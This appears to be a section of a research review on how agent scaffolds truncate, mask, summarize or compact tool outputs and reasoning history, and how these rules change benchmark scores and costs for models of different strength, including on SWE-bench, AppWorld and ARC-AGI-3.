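An agent that recovers missing text incurs the cost of that text again. In *TRACER*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the total cost of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company. Whenever the prompt exceeded a set size, the scaffold shortened the tool outputs in it. This rule is related to output clipping but differs from it in the strict sense, because the model had usually read the outputs once before they were shortened.

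The table gives results on 40 questions that the researchers kept out of training. "Extra calls" is the increase in tool calls after each shortening, compared with runs that kept everything.

| Rule | Correct answers | Tokens compared with full history | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every output to half | 73% | 102.6% | 8.2% |
| Summarize every output to half | 80% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Cut by a fixed share for each type of tool | 76% | 84.1% | 4.5% |
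| Cut by a share chosen for each output (TRACER) | 77% | 69.4% | 2.1% |

Cutting every tool output in half saved no tokens. Lin and colleagues attribute this to repeated tool calls, and repeating one database query could return tens of thousands of tokens. But the number of calls can't be the whole explanation, because summarizing every output led to more extra calls than cutting every output in half, and still used 17 percent fewer tokens than keeping the full history. The result must also depend on what the agent fetched again or how much each method actually removed. The figures for extra calls are also somewhat too high, because the calculation counts a drop in calls as zero, so random variation raises the average.

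TRACER trained a small neural network to set how much of each output to keep, with a penalty for repeated calls. When the scaffold summarized outputs, the network learned to keep 65 percent of database results but only 48 percent of date lookups, which are easy to repeat.

On LOCA-bench, a public benchmark with long contexts, the agent succeeded in 37 percent of attempts with its full history and almost never when the scaffold halved every tool output. It succeeded in 39 percent when the scaffold instead kept 90 percent of the newest output and progressively less of older ones.

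### Deleting text or condensing it

If agents can recover from gaps, a second model that condenses outputs may not be worth its cost. Xiao and colleagues compared both approaches while choosing settings for AgentDiet, their condensing method. They ran Trae Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of bug fixes, with a limit of 50 steps. The scaffold shortened any step longer than 500 tokens after the agent had taken two more steps. The cost column includes the cost of the condensing model.

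| Treatment of long steps | Tasks solved | Average steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65% | 39.7 | 100% |
| Deleted | 58% | 45.4 | 66% |
| Random 75% of tokens deleted | 64% | 45.0 | 79% |
| Condensed by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 42.4 | 80% |
| Condensed by GPT-5 mini | 65% | 38.9 | 78% |

Kumar and Pandey compare the 58 percent success rate for deletion with the 60 percent for condensing with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and find almost no difference in cost. Their comparison leaves out the cost of running the condensing model, and with that included, deletion was clearly cheaper. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest success rate of the five condensing models that Xiao and colleagues tried. The other four had rates between 62 and 65 percent.

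These differences are all small for a sample of 100 tasks, where each success rate has a standard error of about five points. Random deletion came within a point of the best result, so it is hard to credit the condensing model with preserving the right details. The step counts are more informative. Agents needed five or six more steps after either kind of deletion, which suggests they were recovering lost information. Some may have reached the 50-step limit before they finished.

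In the same series of tests, Xiao and colleagues varied the delay before GPT-5 mini condensed a step. This test comes closest to measuring the effect of clipping an output as soon as it arrives.

| Steps before condensing | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 44.9 |
| 1 | 62% | 39.1 |
| 2 | 65% | 38.9 |
| 3 | 66% | 40.3 |

When the output was condensed without a delay, the agent never saw the original. It solved six fewer tasks than with a delay of two steps and took six more steps on average. It cost 92 percent as much as the unmodified agent, compared with 78 percent with the delay. A delay lets the agent read the full text first and lets the condensing model see what the agent did with it, but the test can't separate these two benefits. The difference of six tasks could still be partly chance, but the extra steps also suggest that the delay helps.

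Xiao and colleagues then tested GPT-5 mini with the two-step delay on new tasks. On 200 more tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 64.5 to 66.5 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet and from 50.5 to 52.0 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 300 tasks in seven other programming languages, it fell from 40.0 to 39.0 percent with Claude and rose from 21.7 to 22.7 percent with Gemini. Total costs fell by 21 to 36 percent. In these tests, condensing long steps soon after the agent had read them did no measurable harm.

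### Changing limits in coding tools

Developers of coding tools have repeatedly changed their limits on output length. An early version of Codex stopped collecting a command's output after 10 kilobytes or 256 lines. Karaka, in *codex cli*, raised these limits to 100 kilobytes and 1,024 lines because they interfered with large outputs. The lower limits later returned. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Mario Zechner complained that since August Codex had shown only the first and last 128 lines of longer outputs.

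Another change, *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)*, replaced the line and byte limits with a token limit and a marker that gives the number of tokens removed. But the model's instructions still described the old limits and told it to read files in pieces of at most 250 lines. dylan-hurd-oai (2025) deleted both statements in December. An outdated instruction like this can lead an agent to read files in small pieces to avoid a limit that no longer exists. *Bluesky Thread* describes GPT-5 in Codex restricting its reading in this way, to ranges as short as lines 10 to 20.

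By September 2026, Codex also let users set separate limits for individual external tools, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026). Until then, one limit applied to every tool.

For the test log of 120,000 characters, the rules described so far would show the model very different amounts:

| Rule | Part of the log shown |
|---|---|
| langchain-core, first 500 characters | 0.4% |
| Codex in late 2025, 10 kilobytes from both ends | 9% |
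| Trae Agent, first 16 kilobytes | 14% |
| smolagents, 20,000 characters from both ends | 17% |
| OpenAI's recommendation, 10,000 tokens from both ends | 33% |

If clipping removes a line the agent needs, what it can do next depends on whether the scaffold has kept the full output. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) records an example from a run on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The scaffold later cut a tool result of 26,684 characters to 512 in the prompt but kept the full version in storage.

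A tool that saves long outputs to a file can still lose text if its limit for saving is higher than its limit for clipping. In the command-line version of Cursor, another coding agent, the model saw at most 20,000 characters of a command's output, but the tool saved the full output to a file only above 40,000. A reply in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a version from June 2026, confirmed that outputs between the two limits were clipped without being saved. An agent could therefore recover all of a 45,000-character log but only the first 20,000 characters of a 39,000-character one. The suggested workaround was to write the output to a file and then read the file.

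The effect of such limits on benchmark scores is hard to measure after the fact. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared a limit of 100,000 bytes, the default in a scaffold called deepagents, with one of 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and found no difference. The revised version of the paper withdraws its earlier conclusion that truncation did not explain the scaffold's results. The logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so there was no way to tell whether any output had reached the lower limit. Very few may have done so, because 30,000 bytes is roughly 7,500 tokens, and nine out of ten observations in the trajectories Kumar and Pandey studied were less than about a sixth of that size.

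## Do stronger models lose more from the same rule?

A rule that helps a model that uses long inputs poorly could hurt a stronger one. Several studies have applied the same rule to models of different strength, and their results fit this idea on some tasks and contradict it on others.

### What the claim predicts

For a model *m*, the effect of a rule is:

```
effect(m) = score of m with the rule − score of m with full history
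```

The claim is that this effect becomes less favorable as the model improves, though not necessarily negative. A rule that raises a weak model's score by five points and a strong model's by one fits the claim. A rule that lowers both scores by five points doesn't, even though it hurts the strong model.

An experiment with one model can't show whether a rule's effect changes with model strength. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that masking helped GPT-4 Turbo, but that result doesn't show whether a better model would have gained less. A comparison of two scaffolds on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games has the same limit if it uses only one model. Combining results from separate studies doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks, budgets and scaffolds change along with the model. Testing for a trend requires running a weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks in the same scaffold, each with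 and without the rule.

Even a proper test can mislead. Each effect has a random error, and comparing two effects combines both errors, so detecting a difference between them takes about twice as many tasks as detecting a single effect of the same size. A model that solves 20 percent of the tasks can lose at most 20 points, while one that solves 70 percent can lose up to 70. If researchers rank the models by score with full history, a capable model that handles long inputs badly will count as weak and will also gain from a shorter history, because long inputs lower its score.

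### Five configurations on the same bug fixes

Lindenbauer and colleagues came close to the ideal design. They ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 250 turns. They tested each of five model configurations in three ways: with the full history, with all but the last ten observations masked, and with summaries that covered 21 turns at a time and left the last ten turns intact. Two of the models ran both with and without private reasoning, labeled "thinking" in the table. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

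| Configuration | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |

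The effect of masking shows no trend with model strength. From the weakest model at the top of the table to the strongest at the bottom, it is −2.0, +1.6, +2.8, −4.0 and +1.4 points. Qwen3-Coder 480B, which solved the most tasks, lost nothing measurable under either rule.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking changed by more than chance would easily explain. The 95 percent confidence interval for its loss runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points with masking and from 5.2 to 13.0 points with summaries. The masking result is fragile because its p-value is 0.04 and the study made ten such comparisons. If no rule had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result like this about 40 percent of the time. The loss from summaries is too large to explain this way.

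The two Gemini rows differ only in whether thinking was on. With full history, thinking raised the score by 7.6 points. With masking it added only 0.8 points, and with summaries it lowered the score by 4.6 points. A researcher who tested Gemini only with masking would have concluded that thinking hardly helped. If we treat the runs as independent, the effect of masking was 6.8 points worse with thinking than without it, with an interval of roughly 2 to 12 points.

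Qwen3-32B did not follow the pattern, since thinking raised its score in all three conditions. But its runs barely tested the rules, because half of those with thinking ended within 15 turns. Masking starts after ten turns and the first summary comes after 31, so most runs were never summarized. The 1.8-point gain under summaries is therefore probably noise.

The losses in this experiment follow the use of private reasoning in one model family, not overall strength. Masking removes observations but keeps the reasoning that a model writes in ordinary messages. A thinking model may move that reasoning into private text that the scaffold doesn't return, in which case masking an observation could remove the only record of what the agent had learned. Lindenbauer and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also capped Gemini's thinking at 800 tokens to save money, so the result may not carry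 over to models that reason at length.

### How the settings affect the comparison

All five configurations used a masking window that Lindenbauer and colleagues had chosen by testing several with a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 150 of the tasks. Performance peaked at ten turns and was lower at 20. A longer window might have worked better for Gemini with thinking, in which case part of its loss would come from the window length and not from masking itself.

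The best window also depends on the scaffold. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved to OpenHands and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking on 50 tasks, performance dropped drastically with a window of ten turns. With a window of 58 turns, masking again matched summaries. They suspect that the difference comes from failed edits. SWE-agent's history omits edit attempts with syntax errors, but OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful work. Two studies can therefore use the same rule with the same window size and remove very different amounts of information.

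The settings also affected cost. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, the researchers masked old observations first and summarized only after 43 turns had built up beyond the last ten. This cost 7 percent less than masking alone and 11 percent less than summarizing alone. Combining masking with a summary every 21 turns made the agent less cost-efficient, because masking and summarizing kept invalidating the cache.

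Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took an average of 50 turns with full history, 44 with masking and 52 with summaries. Qwen3-Coder 480B took 15 percent more turns with summaries than with full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues think a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they also asked the summarizer to criticize the agent's progress, the runs became even longer and the agent solved no more tasks.

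Longer runs make it harder to see how much a rule hurts performance, because a 250-turn limit leaves the agent plenty of turns to recover lost information. With a tighter limit, the same rule might lower the score.

### The same rule on three GPT models

The clearest support for the claim comes from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated versions of apps such as Spotify, Venmo and Gmail. In one hard task, the agent must find a workout plan in a notes app and start a playlist long enough to cover it. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on the same 168 tasks. One rule kept only the last five turns, a form of rolling truncation. Another replaced older history with a summary written following general instructions.

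Their own method, ACON, improves the summary instructions. It runs the agent on training tasks with and without summaries and collects the tasks the agent completes only with full history. Another model compares the two histories, identifies what the summary left out and rewrites the instructions. An optional second step uses successful runs to find and remove whatever the agent didn't use.

| Rule | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 chat |
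|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.7% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Last five turns | 39.3% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| General summary | 35.7% | 43.5% | 58.9% |
| ACON summary | 42.3% | 51.2% | 58.3% |
| ACON summary, second step | 32.7% | 56.5% | 62.5% |

Keeping only five turns raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 3.6 points but lowered GPT-4.1's by 10.2 and GPT-5 chat's by 20.3. The effects on the smallest and strongest models differ by 24 points, about three standard errors if the runs are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The rule also shrank GPT-5 chat's lead over GPT-4.1 from 10.7 points with full history to 0.6.

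The results by difficulty show where the pattern comes from. Each cell gives the score with full history, followed by the score with the last five turns.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (57) | 56.1% → 75.4% | 80.7% → 84.2% | 89.5% → 79.0% |
| Medium (48) | 31.2% → 35.4% | 47.9% → 39.6% | 64.6% → 43.8% |
| Hard (63) | 20.6% → 9.5% | 39.7% → 15.9% | 47.6% → 19.1% |

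On hard tasks, GPT-4.1 mini lost 54 percent of its successes and each of the other models lost 60 percent. The stronger models lost more points on these tasks mainly because they had solved more of them to begin with. On easy and medium tasks, the effect ranged from a gain for the smallest model to a loss for the strongest.

These histories were short. Even with nothing removed, the longest prompt in a run averaged less than 10,000 tokens for GPT-4.1 mini, not counting the standing instructions. So what the history contained probably explains the small model's gain better than an overfull context window does. Kang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly called the file system without logging in properly and received the same authorization error each time. When an ACON summary kept only the necessary login steps, the agent logged in and deleted the files as instructed.

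Truncation also saved little computation. All three models took far more steps with five turns of history, about 28 to 31 on average compared with 16 to 18. For GPT-4.1, the extra steps nearly canceled the benefit of shorter prompts, and a measure of the total computation spent on generating actions fell by only 5 percent.

Summaries didn't produce the same steady decline. With the general summary, GPT-4.1 mini's score didn't change, GPT-4.1's fell by 12.5 points and GPT-5 chat's fell by 7.8. But each model wrote its own summaries, so a stronger agent also had a stronger summarizer. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the general summaries for GPT-4.1, the agent's score fell further, from 43.5 to 39.3 percent. Better summaries may therefore have offset part of the stronger models' losses.

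Kang and colleagues developed ACON's instructions from GPT-4.1's own failures and gave them unchanged to the other two models. After the second step, only GPT-4.1 did as well as it had with full history. The instructions may simply fit that model best.

### When the weaker model loses more

Kang and colleagues found the opposite on another benchmark. Each task contained eight trivia questions, and the agent had to search Wikipedia and submit all eight answers at the end. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly.

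| Rule | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Last five turns | 2.4% | 29.3% |
| General summary | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| ACON summary | 23.8% | 37.3% |

With full history, a run took 16 to 20 steps, so an answer found early would drop out of a five-turn window before the run ended unless the agent repeated it in later messages or searched for it again. GPT-4.1 must have done one or the other fairly often, because it kept four fifths of its score, while GPT-4.1 mini lost almost all of its score.

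A stronger model makes better use of a long history, so it can lose more when the scaffold shortens that history. But it is also better at coping with missing information, by writing down what it needs or finding it again. The first effect seems to have mattered more on AppWorld, and the second on the trivia questions.

On OfficeBench, a set of 95 office tasks, the two models hardly differed. Keeping five turns cost GPT-4.1 nine tasks and GPT-4.1 mini seven.

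Summarizing can help a model on one task and hurt the same model on another. On 70 web-browsing tasks from WebVoyager, where every page arrives as a long text description, GPT-4.1 completed 35.7 percent with full history, 42.9 percent with general summaries and 48.6 percent with ACON summaries. On AppWorld, general summaries lowered the same model's score by 12.5 points. If a study tested a weak model on WebVoyager and a strong one on AppWorld, the stronger model would appear to lose more from summarizing even if strength made no difference.

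Kang and colleagues also report that ACON raised the AppWorld score of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, from 25.6 to 33.9 percent. This is weaker evidence about the rule itself because the two scores come from differently trained agents. Both were trained to imitate GPT-4.1, but the ACON version was trained on shortened histories.

### Whole code bases and selected files

Scaffolds also determine what a model sees before it has any history. In a typical coding scaffold, the agent searches a code base and reads a small part of it. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the search and gave the model as much of the code base as would fit in a single prompt. This experiment shows whether choosing material for the model helps weak models more than strong ones, though it doesn't test the effect of deleting history, because the model had no tools and no loop.

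Jiang and colleagues first removed comments, tests and files in other programming languages. If the code still exceeded the context window, a model ranked the files by likely relevance and the program included as many as possible. In the alternative version, a first call selected six files and a second call wrote the fix from those files alone. They compared the two versions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the last two columns, a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts worked.

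| Model | Whole code base | Six files | Whole, any of eight | Six files, any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 15% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 29% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 34% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 49% | 64% | 63% |

Selecting files helped the two weakest models and made almost no difference to the strongest. With one attempt, the benefit fell from five points for the weakest model to minus two for the strongest, a drop well within the range of chance for 100 tasks. With eight attempts, it fell further, from 12 points to minus one. This order fits the claim that stronger models lose more from the same rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained so little from the extra code that the table is better evidence that the rule becomes unnecessary than that it becomes harmful.

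Gemini 1.5 Pro still had trouble with million-token prompts. It solved 32 percent of tasks when the files that needed changes came first and 26 percent when they came last. Removing comments and documentation raised its score from 27 to 32 percent. Using the whole code base cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for OpenHands' CodeAct agent.

On the full 500 tasks, the whole-code-base method solved 38.0 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps for finding and repairing bugs, solved 11.0 percent with the same model. Most of that gap came from parsing failures rather than missing code. Agentless was designed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it often failed to parse Gemini's answers. After Jiang and colleagues fixed the parsing, it solved 32.0 percent. A format mismatch between a model and an old scaffold can therefore look like a loss from withheld information.

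Later results gave less support for replacing an agent with one long prompt. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) found that models failed at fixing bugs from a single prompt even when the prompt was guaranteed to contain the relevant files. In an ordinary agent loop, DeepSeek R1-0528 fixed 30.3 percent of 100 bugs and Qwen3-32B fixed 15.2 percent.

### Removal that depends on the model

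If the best rule depends on the model, a learned context manager should keep different amounts of history for different agents. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) tested this by training a manager to suit each of four agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the manager kept an average of 1,900 tokens for DeepSeek, 3,400 for Kimi, 5,200 for Qwen and 7,000 for GLM. It kept more for the stronger agents, and a fixed summarizing rule helped the weaker agents more.

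Both findings agree with the claim, but the study ranked the agents by their scores with unmanaged history. An agent that handles long inputs poorly would rank low and need more compression, whatever its other abilities. The findings are useful for configuring a scaffold, but they don't establish that general ability explains why some agents need more compression.

Some newer systems let the agent choose what to remove from its context. In *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, cut its costs substantially this way, and its average benchmark score stayed the same. Other models either never compacted their history or compacted it so often that repeated cache invalidation used up much of the saving. So a strong model doesn't necessarily score lower when its history shrinks, at least if it chooses what to remove.

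A strong model won't necessarily use such controls. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) gave models a different set of functions for managing their history. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly three times as accurate on OfficeQA Pro v2 as when the scaffold did the compacting. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less, and Opus 5.5 rarely used the functions. The advantage shrank with larger limits. Both methods shorten the history, so these results don't show how either compares with keeping everything.

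### Rules that developers dropped for newer models

Developers have also removed rules when a new model no longer seemed to need them. An engineer at Anthropic describes an example from a scaffold that builds complete applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't solve this, so the scaffold used context resets, which clear the context window and start a new agent with a written handoff from the previous one.

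With Claude Opus 4.5, the habit largely disappeared. The engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session. The scaffold still compacted the history automatically, so the change replaced a severe form of removal with a milder one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on the newer model. This doesn't imply that they made the results worse, since an unnecessary reset wastes time and tokens but may not lower quality.

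The engineer later simplified the scaffold again for Claude Opus 4.6 by removing the separate sprints, in which the agent had to build one feature at a time. Without them, the new model worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

None of this was a controlled test. Anthropic's account has no scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same tasks with and without resets, and the engineer changed other parts of the scaffold and its prompts between versions. After a more radical simplification failed to match the original results, the engineer removed components one at a time, but judged the effects by reviewing the finished applications. The account is good evidence that a rule can become unnecessary within one model generation, but it doesn't show how much the resets would have hurt Opus 4.5's performance.

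Anthropic has since designed its hosted agent service to make such decisions easier to reverse. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service stores every event of a session outside the context window and lets the scaffold retrieve any part of the record. The company expects future models to need different rules, and it can change what the model sees without losing the original history.

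## What happens when a scaffold discards the model's reasoning and oldest turns?

When Anthropic stopped resetting its agents' context, it did not measure how the resets had affected performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides better measurements, using a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning and deleted old turns. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old turns, the score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model used one sixth as many output tokens.

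### The games and the score

The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. It has 135 games, all made by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses 55 others, called the semi-private set, for its leaderboard and does not publish them.

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few buttons or click on a cell, but nothing explains what the buttons do or what the goal is. In the game ar25, for instance, a blue object moves three cells to the left and an orange one moves three cells to the right, because they are mirror images. In the second level, the mirror's axis becomes movable. The 25 public games have 183 levels. A language model receives every frame as text, along with the number of the current level.

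The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Each level's human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model earns credit for completing a level, but it earns less if it needs more actions relative to the baseline. The formula also rewards progress on the later, harder levels. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

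This way of scoring penalizes forgetting unusually heavily. In ARC-AGI-3, every action an agent uses to rediscover a rule lowers its score, even if it completes the level. By contrast, a coding agent that has lost the contents of a file can read it again and still get full marks for fixing the bug.

### What the official scaffold removed

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. They read some of its attempts and found that the scaffold removed history in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of past moves and any brief notes that accompanied them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages (rolling truncation).

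A limit of 175,000 characters holds roughly 42 frames at one character per cell, since each frame takes about 4,100 characters. It holds half as many if a separator is placed between cells. An agent that NVIDIA built later completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, an average of 36 per level and 265 per game. If each action returns one frame, even an agent this efficient would see little more than the current level. Anything it had learned about the controls on the first level would be gone by the third, unless a later message repeated it.

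The effect of discarding reasoning depends on whether a model writes its conclusions in its reply or only in its private reasoning. Suppose a model presses a button in ar25 and works out that the two objects mirror each other. If it writes this in its reply, the scaffold keeps the sentence and the model can build on it. If it keeps this in its private reasoning and replies only with the button's name, the next prompt contains two frames and that name, and the model has to work out the mirroring again.

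ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, returned only an action without thinking out loud in their replies. In June, the foundation therefore changed the prompt to say that the scaffold would carry the model's text forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 percent, was probably one of the six, so part of the score increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the new prompt.

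The same scaffold thus removed much more from some models than from others. This also seemed a plausible explanation for Lindenbauer and colleagues' finding that masking hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash only when its private reasoning was on, but here there is direct evidence that private thinking replaced visible text.

ARC Prize had originally attributed the poor scores to weaknesses in the models. After studying 160 replays and reasoning traces, it concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its observations into a theory. In ar25, the model named the mirror effect but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Lost reasoning could explain this, since a model that can't remember settling a question might well keep reopening it. But these examples came from a special mode in which the model described its thinking more explicitly, so the scaffold had probably kept more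 of that thinking than usual, and some of the indecision may have come from the model itself.

Truncation could also explain part of another failure. Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on the fourth level of a game called dc22, where it tried five contradictory theories and made long series of identical clicks. If the 175,000-character limit already applied in June, the model's early attempts were no longer in its context by the time it made the later ones.

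Other failures come from keeping a false belief rather than from losing history. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that belief in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes. Agents in Vending-Bench similarly kept repeating an early misreading.

### Two changes and one score

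OpenAI rebuilt the scaffold on its Responses API, the newer of its two developer interfaces. For GPT-5.6, a call to this API can include the ID of the previous response, and the server then restores the earlier reasoning. The server also compacts the conversation when it exceeds a limit, which OpenAI set at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. The two limits are close here because the text is mostly grids, and the tokenizer uses about one token per grid character. The token limit allows more ordinary prose, since a token of prose covers several characters.

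After OpenAI retained the reasoning, it noticed that the model followed more coherent strategies and thought for less time before each action, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

The post describes the settings as successive improvements, but gives a score only for the two together:

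| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 13.3% | Not published |
| Reasoning retained | Not published | 38.3% |

The missing scores matter because the two settings affect each other. Retained reasoning takes up space, so under rolling truncation it would push old frames out of the prompt sooner. Compaction makes room for reasoning, but if the scaffold discards the reasoning first, the summary can preserve only what the model wrote outside it. The two settings may therefore raise the score only slightly when used separately, or one may account for nearly the whole gain. OpenAI said that compaction led to a higher score and fewer output tokens, which suggests that the company had run an intermediate version.

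OpenAI also points out that rolling truncation keeps the prompt nearly full for the rest of the game, which can slightly impair performance. Compaction shortens the prompt, which then fills up again. The gain from compaction may therefore come from both better memory and a shorter average input, which was the goal of earlier pruning experiments.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. OpenAI tested its own model with its own features, five days after ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced a record score of 30.16 percent for a competitor. The post gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. With 25 games, a gain of 25 points equals about six perfect games. That is a lot to attribute to chance, but most of it could come from a few games that became solvable.

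The gain might also be specific to models trained the way OpenAI's are, with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarized. That training hadn't prepared GPT-5.6 Sol for the official scaffold. A model that had learned to work without its earlier reasoning might write better notes and lose less when that reasoning is discarded. OpenAI's experiment can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the information and how much came from using a familiar format.

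OpenAI compared a crude way of removing history with a more careful one, and the careful one did better. Both removed history, so the result also doesn't show that keeping all of it is best. Keeping everything wouldn't have been possible in many games anyway. At NVIDIA's rate of 265 actions per game, the frames alone come to about 1.09 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's context window of 1.05 million.

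### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison of two scaffolds, using OpenAI's next flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores for both. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks privately.

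| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

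This test answers part of the objection to OpenAI's, because ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran it on games that aren't public. It found a gap between the scaffolds at every level of effort. Each score comes from a single run, in line with ARC Prize's testing policy. The Provider Adapter scores vary by about three points with no clear order among the higher efforts, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gaps between the scaffolds are more than ten times as large as that variation.

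News reports usually compare 62.7 percent with 99.9 percent, the best score for each scaffold. However, the first score is for maximum effort and the second is for high effort. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 points at high.

The scaffold with better memory was also cheaper every time. It cost about a third less at maximum effort and 60 percent less at medium. Astra may have needed fewer actions, or less reasoning before each one, with more of the game in memory. In games that both scaffolds solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times as fast. Those figures cover 167 combinations of game and effort level, out of 480 if ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels. They leave out every game that Astra failed under the Standard harness, and it probably wasted the most tokens on those.

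A spending limit could have widened the gap. In June, ARC Prize announced a hard maximum cost per game, and a model that has to reason through the game again before each action reaches such a limit after fewer actions. The policy's $10,000 cap per run evidently didn't apply here, since all twelve runs cost more than that.

#### The runs without private reasoning

Two rows of the table give some evidence about the two settings separately. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high with no private reasoning (35.2 percent) as with a little (17.5 percent). More thinking usually helps, but this result makes sense if the scaffold discards private thinking. With reasoning off, the model has to work things out in its visible reply, which it can carry forward. At low effort, some of that work would move to private text and disappear before the next action. At higher efforts, better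 decisions and better notes would gradually make up for the loss. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and a single run per setting can't confirm it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If the reasoning-off setting does turn off private reasoning, the scaffold had no reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. Astra's gain in these runs must then have come from compaction or from some other difference in what the two scaffolds carry forward.

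The evidence that retaining reasoning itself matters is therefore mostly indirect. It consists of OpenAI's description of how GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior changed, the silent replies of earlier GPT models, and the odd drop at low effort.

#### Notes and old messages in September

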